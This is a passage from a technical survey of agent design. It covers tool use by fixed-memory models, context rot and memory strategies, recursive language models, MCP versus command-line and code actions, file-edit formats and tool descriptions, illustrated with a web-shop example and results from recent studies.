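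The paper first proves a limit on models with a fixed memory. Such a model has only so many states from which to generate an answer, so it can reliably give only a fixed number of different answers. The number of possible answers to a problem such as adding two n-digit numbers grows with n, so past some size the model must fail on a definite share of problems, however many reasoning steps it writes. A single tool call does not remove the limit, because the model still has to generate everything after the result from its fixed memory. But if the model can return to an external memory as often as it needs, training on suitable examples can in theory produce a model that handles problems of any length.

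In the experiments, the tool gave the model commands to move pointers through the text one token at a time and read from them. The training examples wrote out methods such as long addition as a series of these commands. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers without error. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, it also multiplied 1,000-digit numbers by one- or two-digit numbers without error. Versions that could not use the tool, or could use it only once, hardly generalized.

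The transformers failed to generalize to longer problems, even with the same tool and the same examples. Pythia was right 79% of the time when it multiplied a 20-digit number by a single digit, but no more than 5% of the time at the longer lengths tested. The theoretical limit doesn't apply to transformers, because their memory grows with the text. Their failure shows that a model can learn far less than it is able to express.

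The Tower of Hanoi remained hard. Mamba, trained on puzzles with up to eight disks, solved 49% of those with 12 in the best of ten training runs. The other models did not get beyond eight disks. The tool kept track of the disks, but the model still had to write all 4,095 moves. If its mistakes were independent, even one in about 5,700 moves would make it fail about half the puzzles.

Malach and colleagues also compared the two ways of using tools in a simple programming task, in which a variable had to pass through a chain of files. They fine-tuned a Mamba model and a Pythia transformer of the same size on about 100,000 example runs from each of three agents. On small projects, Pythia did at least as well as Mamba, and it repaired over 90% of them when it imitated a real coding agent. On projects larger than those in training, Mamba did better, but only if its examples came from agents that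 ran the code, fixed a few files and ran it again. When the agents in the examples printed every file before making all the changes, Mamba failed on large projects too.

All of these models learned to use their tools from thousands of worked examples, so a designer who connects a pointer tool to a model with fixed weights should not expect the same result. The comparison between the agents is more widely useful, because any model with limited memory benefits from fetching information when it needs it.

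### What to move, and what each call costs

A step is well suited to a tool if an exact procedure exists for it and the work grows with the input while the request stays short. The tool should also be able to read the input directly and either return a short result or send a long one to its destination without passing it through the model. The model should handle steps that have no exact procedure and select what to compute.

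Suppose the shop's owner asks how much the double discounts have cost. The model has to decide whether a loyalty credit counts as a discount, or ask the owner. It then writes a query, and the database applies it to 40,000 orders and returns one total. The model checks whether the total is plausible and explains it. If the orders came with free-text complaints, the model might also have to sort those, since no simple program can reliably tell an angry joke from a refund request.

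For small jobs, the model may do better without the tool. Suppose the model that adds correctly 99.9% of the time writes correct programs 95% of the time. With 20 orders, it gets the total right 98% of the time on its own, which is better than the program. The two are about equal at 50 orders, and at 400 the model alone is right only 67% of the time, while the program is still right 95% of the time. A program is also easier to test. The agent can run it on three orders with a known total, or on the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes seven moves. If a wrong program isn't tested, it will apply the same mistake to every order.

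Each call also uses tokens, and its result usually counts again as input at every later step. A 2,000-token result that arrives at step 5 of a 30-step run adds 50,000 input tokens over the remaining 25 steps, although providers often charge less for repeated input. Calls also take time, because the model must wait for the harness to return a result. At two seconds per call, solving the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi with one call per move takes eight and a half minutes, while a program can produce all 255 moves in a single call.

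More tool calls do not necessarily improve accuracy. Lin and Xu tried a training method that rewarded their model for running code earlier. The model then made its first call about 1,000 tokens into its answer, down from about 4,000, and its average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 did not measurably change.

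## Keeping notes and state outside the model

Suppose the owner of the web shop asks the agent which suppliers take back unsold stock, and tells it to ignore contracts that expired before 2026. The shop has 200 contracts of 5,000 tokens each, a million tokens in all. Some models can accept that much at once, but models often suffer from context rot, meaning they do worse on long inputs, even ones that fit.

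### Why long inputs hurt

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of input length from the difficulty of finding information by inserting unrelated essays between the facts and the question in short problems. With 30,000 tokens in the input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, yet its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%. Replacing the essays with blank space also lowered accuracy, but not in every case. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths problems, while Gemini gained 6.2.

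*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss to competing content. With neutral filler, four of five small open models stayed at 97% to 100% accuracy up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did up to 32,000. When the filler was worded like the statement the model had to find, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The contracts are closer to the second case, because nearly all have a clause about returns.

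Masking filler so that the model cannot attend to it may itself lower performance. In the later paper's retrieval test, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when they masked the filler, which seems to leave only length as a cause, but the masking may have contributed to the drop.

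The effect also depends on the task. Frontier models can find one phrase among more than a million tokens, as Zhang, Kraska and Khattab note in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), but they struggle at far shorter lengths when the answer depends on almost every line. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, still lost accuracy as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and that they made least use of evidence near the middle of the input.

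An agent's input grows with each step, and much of it may record failed attempts. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models answering hard questions by searching. In 58.2% of its runs on the BrowseComp benchmark, GLM-4.7 either gave up or gave a wrong answer that it had called uncertain, usually long before its context window was full. The models also failed this way on questions they answered correctly in most of their other attempts. Among runs of similar length, these failures were more common when more of the steps had made no progress. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching lowered the rate only to 57.8%, so a designer has to change what the input contains.

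### Dropping and summarising

The simplest change is to drop old observations, as SWE-agent did with all but the last five. The harness can also have the model summarise the record and continue from the summary, or give part of the job to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own context window, which returns only its conclusions. Xia and colleagues compared seven versions of these methods. The table averages their results over three benchmarks.

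| Method | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Tool calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy | Tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 54.4% | 16 | 51.8% | 20 |
| Summarise at a set length | 59.3% | 52 | 60.4% | 47 |
| Summarise every ten turns | 60.7% | 35 | 58.2% | 50 |
| Summarise when stuck | 59.3% | 35 | 60.3% | 44 |
| At a set length, drop all tool results but the last | 60.3% | 27 | 59.5% | 31 |
| Keep tool results from the last three turns | 60.1% | 31 | 59.9% | 35 |
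| The same, plus summaries | 62.9% | 33 | 60.2% | 35 |
| Use sub-agents | 64.9% | 44 | 57.5% | 45 |

Every remedy did better than keeping everything, but most of the differences between remedies were small. Sub-agents gave Qwen3.5 its best result of the seven and GLM-4.7 its worst. Xia and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3.5's greater skill as an agent.

Part of the gain comes from searching longer, since every remedy also led to more tool calls. Extra runs can also raise accuracy. When Xia and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 eight times per question with no remedy and took a majority vote among its confident answers, it averaged 69.4%.

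Summarising earlier did not clearly help. On BrowseComp, lowering the threshold for summarising from 64,000 tokens to 32,000 cut Qwen3.5's inconclusive endings from 20.2% of runs to 2.4%. But the share of runs that ended without any answer rose from 16.0% to 38.0%, and accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, well within the variation between runs.

Dropping or summarising parts of the record can remove information the agent still needs. The owner's instruction to ignore expired contracts is one sentence at the start of a long record. A summary such as "60 contracts checked, 4 accept returns" omits it, and the agent may then include expired contracts with no sign that anything is wrong. The harness can prevent this by keeping the owner's exact words outside the part it shortens.

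### Notes, plans and searches

An agent can also write its findings and its plan to a file before the harness drops the text they came from. For the contracts, the file might look like this:

```
041  Hallam Textiles   returns within 60 days, clause 7.2
042  Brook & Son       no returns, clause 5
Next: 043. Ignore contracts that expired before 2026.
```

The clause numbers let the agent check a finding without rereading the whole contract, and the last line records the agent's place and the constraint.

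Notes still lose detail, so it helps to keep the full record as well. *PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes what is in the model's input at a given step from what the agent can reach through its tools. Its agent uses code to search a log of its own run, for example to find when its score changed. The agent can therefore recover a detail that its notes omit, but only if it searches for it.

Notes can also go stale. If Hallam Textiles shortens its return period to 30 days, the file will still list 60. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in its author's own systems, including a README file that gave three different counts of the same library. One remedy is to store a hash with each note, a short fingerprint computed from the source document. When the agent loads the note, the harness recomputes the hash, and a mismatch shows that the document has changed. This evidence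 is one engineer's experience, not measurements. The same work lists two 2026 studies with null or conflicting results on whether instruction files in a repository help coding agents at all.

### The contracts in tokens

The savings from searching depend on the job. In this example, the instructions take 2,000 tokens, and the agent makes five searches that return 1,000 tokens each, then opens 12 contracts. The agent calls the model once at the start and once after each of the 17 results. In the version with notes, it writes a 200-token note after each result, and the harness then drops the result. The counts include all input tokens except the model's short tool calls.

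| Method | Total input tokens | Largest single input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read all 200 contracts in one call | 1,002,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Search and keep every result | 501,000 | 67,000 |
| Search and keep only notes | 128,200 | 10,200 |
| Read each contract in its own call, then combine the notes | 1,442,000 | 42,000 |

Searching saves tokens because the agent never reads 188 of the contracts. Dropping results saves more because the harness would otherwise resend them at every step. *TraceLab* (2026) observed this pattern in real coding sessions, where the harness resends very large records and adds only small results. Price discounts for repeated input would narrow the cost gap between the two search methods.

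Searching can also miss contracts. If five suppliers accept returns and the search finds each of their contracts 90% of the time, the agent finds all five only 59% of the time. The last method is safer when the owner needs a complete list. It uses more tokens than a single call, but the model never processes more than 42,000 at once.

### Errors that become memories

If the agent misreads contract 41, it may write "no returns" in its notes. Once the contract has left its input, that note is its only record of the contract, and later steps build on the mistake. The risk grows when a model repeatedly rewrites its notes into general lessons.

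Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update a file of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing them. Both methods used the same solutions, so the repeated piecemeal rewriting caused the drop.

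They also let four newer models manage their own memory over 400 steps. The table gives their accuracy on the puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Highest point | Step 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the fall from the highest point exaggerates it, and Claude Sonnet 5 still ended 8 points above its score without memory. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below theirs, so a model with memory can end up performing worse than it would without it.

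Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the models merged experiences that had little in common and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, much like the summary that omitted expired contracts. Unprocessed records worked better. Agents that could choose between keeping, deleting and combining records mostly kept them, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to combine them. But such records grow without limit, so an agent will eventually need summaries too. A designer can keep the originals and link each summary to them.

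### Traces of past work

An agent may not need a note if its work leaves a visible trace. For example, an agent that moves each contract to a "done" folder after reading it can see which contracts remain. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

They define an artifact as an observation o that guarantees that the agent made a different observation o′ earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees a folded page, she knows that she must have seen it unfolded before.

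Their theorem concerns a history H with at least one artifact and m observations, where m is greater than 1. It states that a shorter history H′, with m − 1 observations, is just as informative about the next observation:

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof removes o′ from the history H to get H′. The information in H equals the information in H′ plus whatever o′ adds once H′ is known. The artifact is still in H′ and implies o′, so o′ adds nothing. With k artifacts that point to different observations, the same step removes k observations.

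The proof requires the artifact to determine when o′ occurred, whereas the definition requires only that o′ occurred earlier. Alice might not be able to tell from a folded page whether she saw it unfolded two steps ago or ten. The theorem therefore covers fewer artifacts than the definition does.

The theorem doesn't establish that a learning agent will need less memory, so Martin and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 13 × 13 cells. The agent saw only a noisy black-and-white image of the cells around it and received a reward for reaching a hidden goal. It used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move as a weighted sum of pixels, so an agent with fewer weights had less memory. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs.

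| Weights per move | No path | Shortest path drawn | Agent's own fading trail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights and the shortest path drawn on the floor earned more than three times as much as an agent with 64 weights and no path. The paper estimates that the path saves at most 48 weights per move, but 48 looks more like a minimum, since the 64-weight agent earned so much less. Longer paths, random paths, misleading paths and even geometric landmarks also helped some agents. Deep Q-networks, which use a neural network instead of a weighted sum, generally gained less from the shortest path.

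These results are weaker evidence about memory than they first appear. The researchers drew the shortest path themselves, so it showed the agent the way to a place it had never been. For the linear agent, changing the number of weights also changed how much of the image it received, so the effect of memory capacity is mixed with the effect of visual input. Only the fading trail recorded the agent's own past, and its one statistically significant result compares a 256-weight agent with the trail to a 400-weight agent without it. Without a path, the 400-weight agent happened to do worse than the 256-weight agent, which tilted that comparison in the trail's favor.

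Unlike these agents, a language model with fixed weights has to interpret a trace without further training, so a folder named "done" is a better trace than an unexplained change in file dates.

### Recursive Language Models

A Recursive Language Model (RLM) keeps the whole input outside the model, in a Python variable. The model starts with only a description of the variable, such as its length and first few characters. It writes code to examine the text, the harness runs the code, and the model receives a shortened version of the output. This repeats until the model returns an answer, which it can also assemble in a variable.

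The code can call a language model too, which makes the method recursive. For the contracts, the model might write:

```
notes = []
for contract in context:
    notes.append(llm_query("Expiry date and return terms?\n" + contract))
answer = llm_query("Which suppliers with contracts that had not expired "
                   "before 2026 accept returns?\n" + "\n".join(notes))
```

This is the last method in the token table. The loop makes 200 sub-agent calls, but the main model writes only a few lines and never receives the contracts. If it had to request each sub-agent separately, it would write 200 requests. The variable, like the tape in the previous section, stores information that the model can't hold.

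Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested RLMs on four benchmarks. CodeQA has questions about code repositories, and BrowseComp+ has questions whose answers are scattered across 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify and count almost every entry in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs has questions about pairs of entries. The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls its code made. At depth 3, those calls can start RLMs of their own.

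| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without model calls in its code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
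| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two benchmarks, an ordinary coding agent with the input in a file did about as well as an RLM, so most of the gain there comes from keeping the text out of the context window. OOLONG has only 50 tasks, so the 12-point gap between GPT-5 alone and the depth-1 RLM could be partly luck. OOLONG-Pairs is the clearest case for calling models from code. The coding agent scored 4.8 on it, and the depth-1 RLM scored 58.0.

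At depth 1, the average cost per task ranged from $0.11 on CodeQA to $0.99 on BrowseComp+. On OOLONG the RLM cost $0.43, about three times as much as GPT-5 alone, and on OOLONG-Pairs it cost $0.33, about twice as much. A few very long runs account for much of the extra cost, and the median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of the model alone. Models also need different instructions. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks until Zhang, Kraska and Khattab added a warning to its prompt.

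A small independent test, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), found less benefit. It ran DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 once on 20 tasks per condition. When asked to find a single phrase in a long text, both models succeeded every time on their own, but as depth-1 RLMs they succeeded in 85% and 90% of cases, respectively. DeepSeek's average time also rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. On OOLONG, Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% to 60.0%, while DeepSeek's rose from 0% to 42.1%. DeepSeek's rise is weak evidence of better reasoning, because it had found answers on its own but scored zero for putting them in the wrong format. Some of Kimi K2's failures as an RLM were also formatting errors.

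*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) proposes a more predictable successor. It gives the model a fixed set of tested operations, such as splitting a text, asking a question of each part and merging the answers, instead of letting it write any program. The maximum number of calls is therefore known before the run starts, but the model can no longer invent a different way to work through the text.

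## Choosing the actions an agent can take and how they are expressed

An agent's designer chooses what the agent can do and the form in which the model has to write each action. Whenever an agent acts on other software, there is a trade-off between a fixed set of operations, which makes the agent more predictable, and free-form code, which lets it do things the designer did not plan for.

### Four forms of action

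Suppose the web shop's agent has to refund 4.00 on order 812. As a structured tool call, this might be:

```
{"name": "shop_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 812, "amount_cents": 400}}
```

As a shell command, the same refund might be:

```
shop refund --order-id 812 --amount-cents 400
```

In Python, it might be:

```
shop.refund(order_id=812, amount_cents=400)
```

Structured calls, commands and code can all run the same function in the shop's software. Structured calls often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools with descriptions and typed arguments, and any compatible harness can offer them to a model. Common command-line programs need no such list, because models' training data covers them. It doesn't cover the shop's own commands, so the model would have to read their help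 text. Code can also store results, repeat an action and choose between actions without going back to the model.

Agents can also use clicks and keystrokes. On the shop's admin page, the agent would open the order, click "Refund", click the amount field, type "4.00" and click "Confirm". This works with almost any software made for people, but the refund takes five actions, and the harness can't detect from a click's coordinates that it will pay out money.

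The forms also differ in how easily people can control them. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) argues, from design rather than measurements, that an MCP server limits the agent to the operations it exposes and can record who called what, whereas a shell lets the agent delete files and leaves an unreliable history.

### The same actions through MCP and a command line

Comparisons of MCP with command lines often change much more than the form of the action. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses and five models on one task, which involved six operations on a code repository. In thirteen pairs of runs with the same harness and model, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run. The harness made a more consistent difference. With no MCP tools attached, the number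 of tokens used in a typical run differed between harnesses by a factor of up to 28.

In the same study, agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use. In one configuration, a mistyped setting gave the MCP server a wrong credential, so the repository's host refused every call the server made, yet the run looked like an ordinary partial failure. Correcting the setting cut the share of MCP spending that went on failed runs from over 40% to 12.9%. A designer should therefore check which calls the agent made, and whether they worked, before blaming an interface.

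Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, compared the interfaces under much tighter control by generating both from one contract. At each step, the contract lists the available operations, the type of each argument, the values it can take and the native command that carries the operation out. One renderer turns these entries into MCP-style tools and another turns them into commands. To walk to a desk in a simulated house, the model either calls the tool `alfworld__go` with the destination "desk 1" or writes:

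```
bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'
```

Each interface has its own decoder, but both decoders produce the same internal action. The same code then checks the action, translates it into the native command `go to desk 1` and executes it. With either interface, the model starts from the same state and has the same task, information and budget.

Six models were tested on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 100 shopping tasks in WebShop and 100 science tasks in ScienceWorld. The ALFWorld score is the percentage of tasks solved, while WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit on a scale of 0 to 100.

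| Model | ALFWorld, command line | ALFWorld, MCP | WebShop, command line | WebShop, MCP | ScienceWorld, command line | ScienceWorld, MCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 41.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
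| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

Neither interface is better overall. The command line did better in ten of the 18 comparisons and MCP in eight. Without Qwen3-14B's 36.6-point loss on ALFWorld, the average gap is half a point in favour of MCP. Most of the gaps could be due to chance. If the two scores are treated as separate samples of 134 tasks, scores near 50% must differ by about 12 points to be statistically significant, and only Qwen3-14B's gap on ALFWorld is that large. A task-by-task comparison might show that the gaps of about 10 points for Qwen3-8B and Gemini on ALFWorld are also significant.

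Qwen3-14B fully solved 35% of the WebShop tasks with MCP and 22% with the command line, so its reversal is firmer than its 4.9-point gain on WebShop suggests. With MCP, it used 54,900 more tokens per task than with the command line on ALFWorld, but 35,000 fewer on WebShop.

Badly formed calls don't seem to explain its collapse on ALFWorld, since 22.6% of its attempted actions failed with either interface. The interfaces also changed which valid actions models chose. On WebShop, for example, MCP shifted about 6% of Qwen3-14B's actions from searching to clicking.

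To find the source of the effect, Shi and colleagues divided each interface into three parts: how it presents the available actions, what form the model's answer must take, and how it reports results and errors. Each part could come from MCP or from the command line, which gives eight combinations. For each of 338 situations from the environments, they sampled eight answers per combination, 21,632 in all.

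The answer format often had the largest effect on whether the harness could read the action. For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, changing only the answer format from MCP to the command line raised the share of unreadable answers from 1% to 87% with the MCP presentation, and from 0% to 89% with the command-line presentation. The parts also interacted strongly, so choosing the best version of each part separately may not produce the best combination.

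These failure rates are not typical of complete runs. Averaged over the other two parts, the command-line form raised Qwen3-32B's failure rate on ALFWorld by 84.4 percentage points, so the complete command-line interface must have failed often in the probes. In full runs, only 5.7% of the model's command-line attempts failed. The probes used more random sampling, which may explain some of the difference. The probes are better evidence of which part causes failures than of how often it does.

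Shi and colleagues also compared the full runs in pairs, looking for the first step at which the action, its result or the handling of an error differed. They found such a step in 1,889 of 2,004 pairs (94.3%), usually near the beginning. Most of these pairs diverged because the model chose a different action. Attributing all of this divergence to the interface would require knowing how often two runs with the same interface diverge, since agents aren't fully repeatable even at a sampling temperature of zero.

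In one pair, the agent had to buy a men's dress shirt. With MCP it searched successfully, but its command failed because the apostrophe in "men's" ended the quoted text early:

```
bench webshop search --query 'men's dress shirts cotton spandex ...'
```

The agent removed the apostrophe and tried again, but this run took a different course and reached its step limit without buying anything. The MCP run bought a suitable shirt.

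### Repairing the expression without changing the action

A model may choose a sensible action, write it incorrectly and then switch to a different action when the harness reports an error. Shi and colleagues designed a repair method, DART, to prevent this switch. After a failure that leaves the environment unchanged, the model chooses an action in a neutral JSON format. If the action is valid, the harness locks the operation and all its arguments, and the model only has to write that action in the required syntax. If this attempt fails, the model gets one more, in which it may correct the syntax but not change the action.

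For example, an agent on WebShop had to select a pillow size written as `18''x18''`. The shell removed the quotation marks, so the command specified `18x18`, which was not on the page. DART held the intended size fixed while the model corrected the quoting, and the agent completed the purchase.

DART raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score in all six combinations of environment and interface. The gains, in the table's order of environments, were 1.5, 0.8 and 6.7 points with the command line and 9.0, 4.4 and 5.3 points with MCP. With MCP, DART also reduced token use by 4,300 to 27,100 tokens per task.

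It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from repairing syntax. In the main experiment, only 0.4% of Gemini's attempts on WebShop with MCP failed, or about three attempts over all 100 tasks. A 4.4-point gain would require improvement on at least five tasks, even if each went from no credit to full credit. DART also intervenes when an action runs but makes no progress, first by asking the model to choose again. A fairer test would compare DART with a harness that gives the model the same chance to reconsider but doesn't hold the choice fixed.

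All the models in this study were small or mid-sized. The Qwen3 models have 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two are "Flash" models, which their makers offer as faster, cheaper options. The scores of the strongest of the six, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, never differed by more than 4 points between the interfaces. Frontier models may be even less sensitive to the choice of interface, but the study did not include any.

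### Actions written as code

Code lets one action combine many calls and filter the results before the model reads them. To look for double discounts, the shop's agent could write:

```
orders = shop.list_orders(year=2026)
double = [o for o in orders if len(o.discounts) > 1]
print(len(double), [o.id for o in double[:5]])
```

A full list of 40,000 orders at 30 tokens each would take 1.2 million tokens, but the model receives only a count and five order numbers. A structured tool could return the same result only if its designer had anticipated the question.

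Anthropic's 2025 engineering post *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce customer record. With structured calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again as an argument, which Anthropic estimates could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the model writes code to do the copying instead, the code passes the transcript directly from one service to the other. This can also keep customers' details out of the model's input, but the designer has to provide a secure place to run the model's code and limit what that code can use.

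CodeAct, a 2024 method in which agents act by writing Python, popularized this approach. Its reported success rate was up to 20% higher than that of structured formats, with 30% fewer turns, on tasks that need several tools. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 14 more recent models, using 309 requests from a standard benchmark. The models either made structured calls in JSON or wrote a Python script that called the same functions.

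Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with Python as with JSON, but the average over all 14 was slightly lower with Python, 77.0% against 78.6%, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with it. These three OpenAI models often typed the characters `\n` where a script needed a real line break, so their scripts crashed. Without them, the averages are 82.3% for Python and 78.0% for JSON. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, but GPT-5.4-mini had this problem and GPT-5-nano, released seven months earlier, did not. A designer therefore still has to test the particular model.

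Code had a clear advantage when a request needed very many calls at once. Using JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call when a request needed up to 70, but it succeeded on only 75% of requests that needed 72 and none that needed 100. It made all 100 calls when it wrote a script. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 in JSON, so this limit depends on the model. Scripts used fewer tokens than JSON for requests with more than about 26 calls, and more tokens for smaller requests.

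The functions in this test only returned their arguments, so the test measured whether models could write calls correctly. It could not measure how well they used real results, and using results well is the main reason to filter data in code.

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 65 real software repair tasks. They used three models and tested each with six sets of tools that had similar capabilities, repeating every combination ten times per task, for 11,700 runs. The agents solved similar shares of the tasks with each set. Agents that acted only through Python took up to 41.6% fewer steps and used up to 56.3% fewer tokens than agents that had only a shell, because they did more in each step.

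Another set added small structured tools for searching, viewing and editing to the shell. These made the agents more consistent, which Xu and colleagues measured as the chance that nine attempts at the same task all succeed:

| Model | Shell only | Shell and small tools | Python only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

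For the weakest model, the gain amounts to solving about six tasks in 65 instead of one. The small tools reduced malformed commands and broken edits, which were more common in weaker models. For the two stronger models, the tools raised token use by splitting up work that a single shell command could do. Designers therefore have more reason to choose small structured tools for a weak model, while a strong model may use fewer tokens when it acts through code.

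Tools that only gave the model a place to write down its reasoning or hypotheses had little effect. Restricting a coding agent to running code may also matter little. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Patel et al., 2026) found that this changed pass rates by less than 3 points.

### Formats for editing files

Coding agents also need a way to express changes to a file. The simplest is to write out the whole file again. For a 400-line script at 10 tokens per line, that takes 4,000 tokens to change one line, and the model may alter something else by accident. A unified diff, the format that the version-control program git displays, contains only the changed lines and a few around them:

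```
@@ -41,3 +41,2 @@
 total = subtotal
 total -= discount
-total -= discount
```

The numbers in the first line give the position and length of the passage before and after the change. *SWE-Tester* (2026) avoids this format because language models often get the line numbers wrong. Its alternative, search and replace, needs none. The model gives the old text and the new text:

```
old:  total -= discount
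      total -= discount
new:  total -= discount
```

The old text has to match only one place in the file. Here a single line would match twice, so the model has to include both lines.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of coding agents, finds that many have settled on editing files by replacing exact text. This suggests that the format works well in practice, although developers may also have copied each other. Aider, one of the agents examined, has 13 edit formats and picks one according to the model. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) argues that scattered fragments are an unnatural way for models to write code. To combine the strengths of diffs and full rewrites, it proposes diffs that rewrite a whole block or function at a time.

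Exact matching fails if the model gets a single space wrong. The tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) therefore tries nine ways of finding the old text, starting with an exact match and then trying looser ones, such as ignoring indentation. If several passages have the same first and last lines as the old text, one of these methods can choose a passage whose middle has a similarity score of only 0.3 out of 1. Loose matching avoids retries but could change the wrong passage, so the harness should show the model the result, as SWE-agent's editor does.

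### Choosing, naming and describing tools

A designer has to decide which operations to offer as tools. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a 2025 post, recommends building a few tools for important jobs rather than one for every function of the underlying software. A traditional program can read an entire address book with little computation, but a model has to process every entry as tokens, so a tool that searches contacts suits it better than one that lists them all. One tool could also find a free time and schedule a meeting, replacing separate tools for listing people, listing events and creating an event.

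Combining operations saves calls but removes points at which the model or a person could stop. In the web shop, one tool could safely collect an order's payments, discounts and messages, because it only reads them. But if one tool both found and refunded double discounts, neither the model nor a person would have a chance to notice before the refund that one of the discounts was a loyalty credit.

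Names help a model tell similar tools apart. Anthropic suggests starting a tool's name with the service it searches, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`, and naming an argument `user_id` instead of `user` when it takes an identifier. It found that putting the service's name before or after the operation made a noticeable difference, but the better order varied by model. Using readable names in results instead of long random identifiers also reduced errors.

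Tool descriptions should explain what an experienced colleague would take for granted, such as special query formats. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, the model kept adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results. The engineers corrected this by improving the description.

An error message should help the model make its next call. Suppose the shop's agent enters "4.00" as the amount in cents. "Invalid input" leaves it guessing. A better message would be:

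```
amount_cents must be a whole number, such as 400 for 4.00.
No refund was made. You can try again.
```

The second line matters because an agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through may pay twice. The error messages in the study by Shi and colleagues likewise stated whether anything had changed, whether the agent could retry and which values it could use.

Tools can also let the model choose how much detail to receive. In one of Anthropic's examples, a detailed reply from the messaging service Slack took 206 tokens and a concise one took 72. The concise reply omitted identifiers that the model would need for further calls, so the model had to be able to request the detailed one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default.

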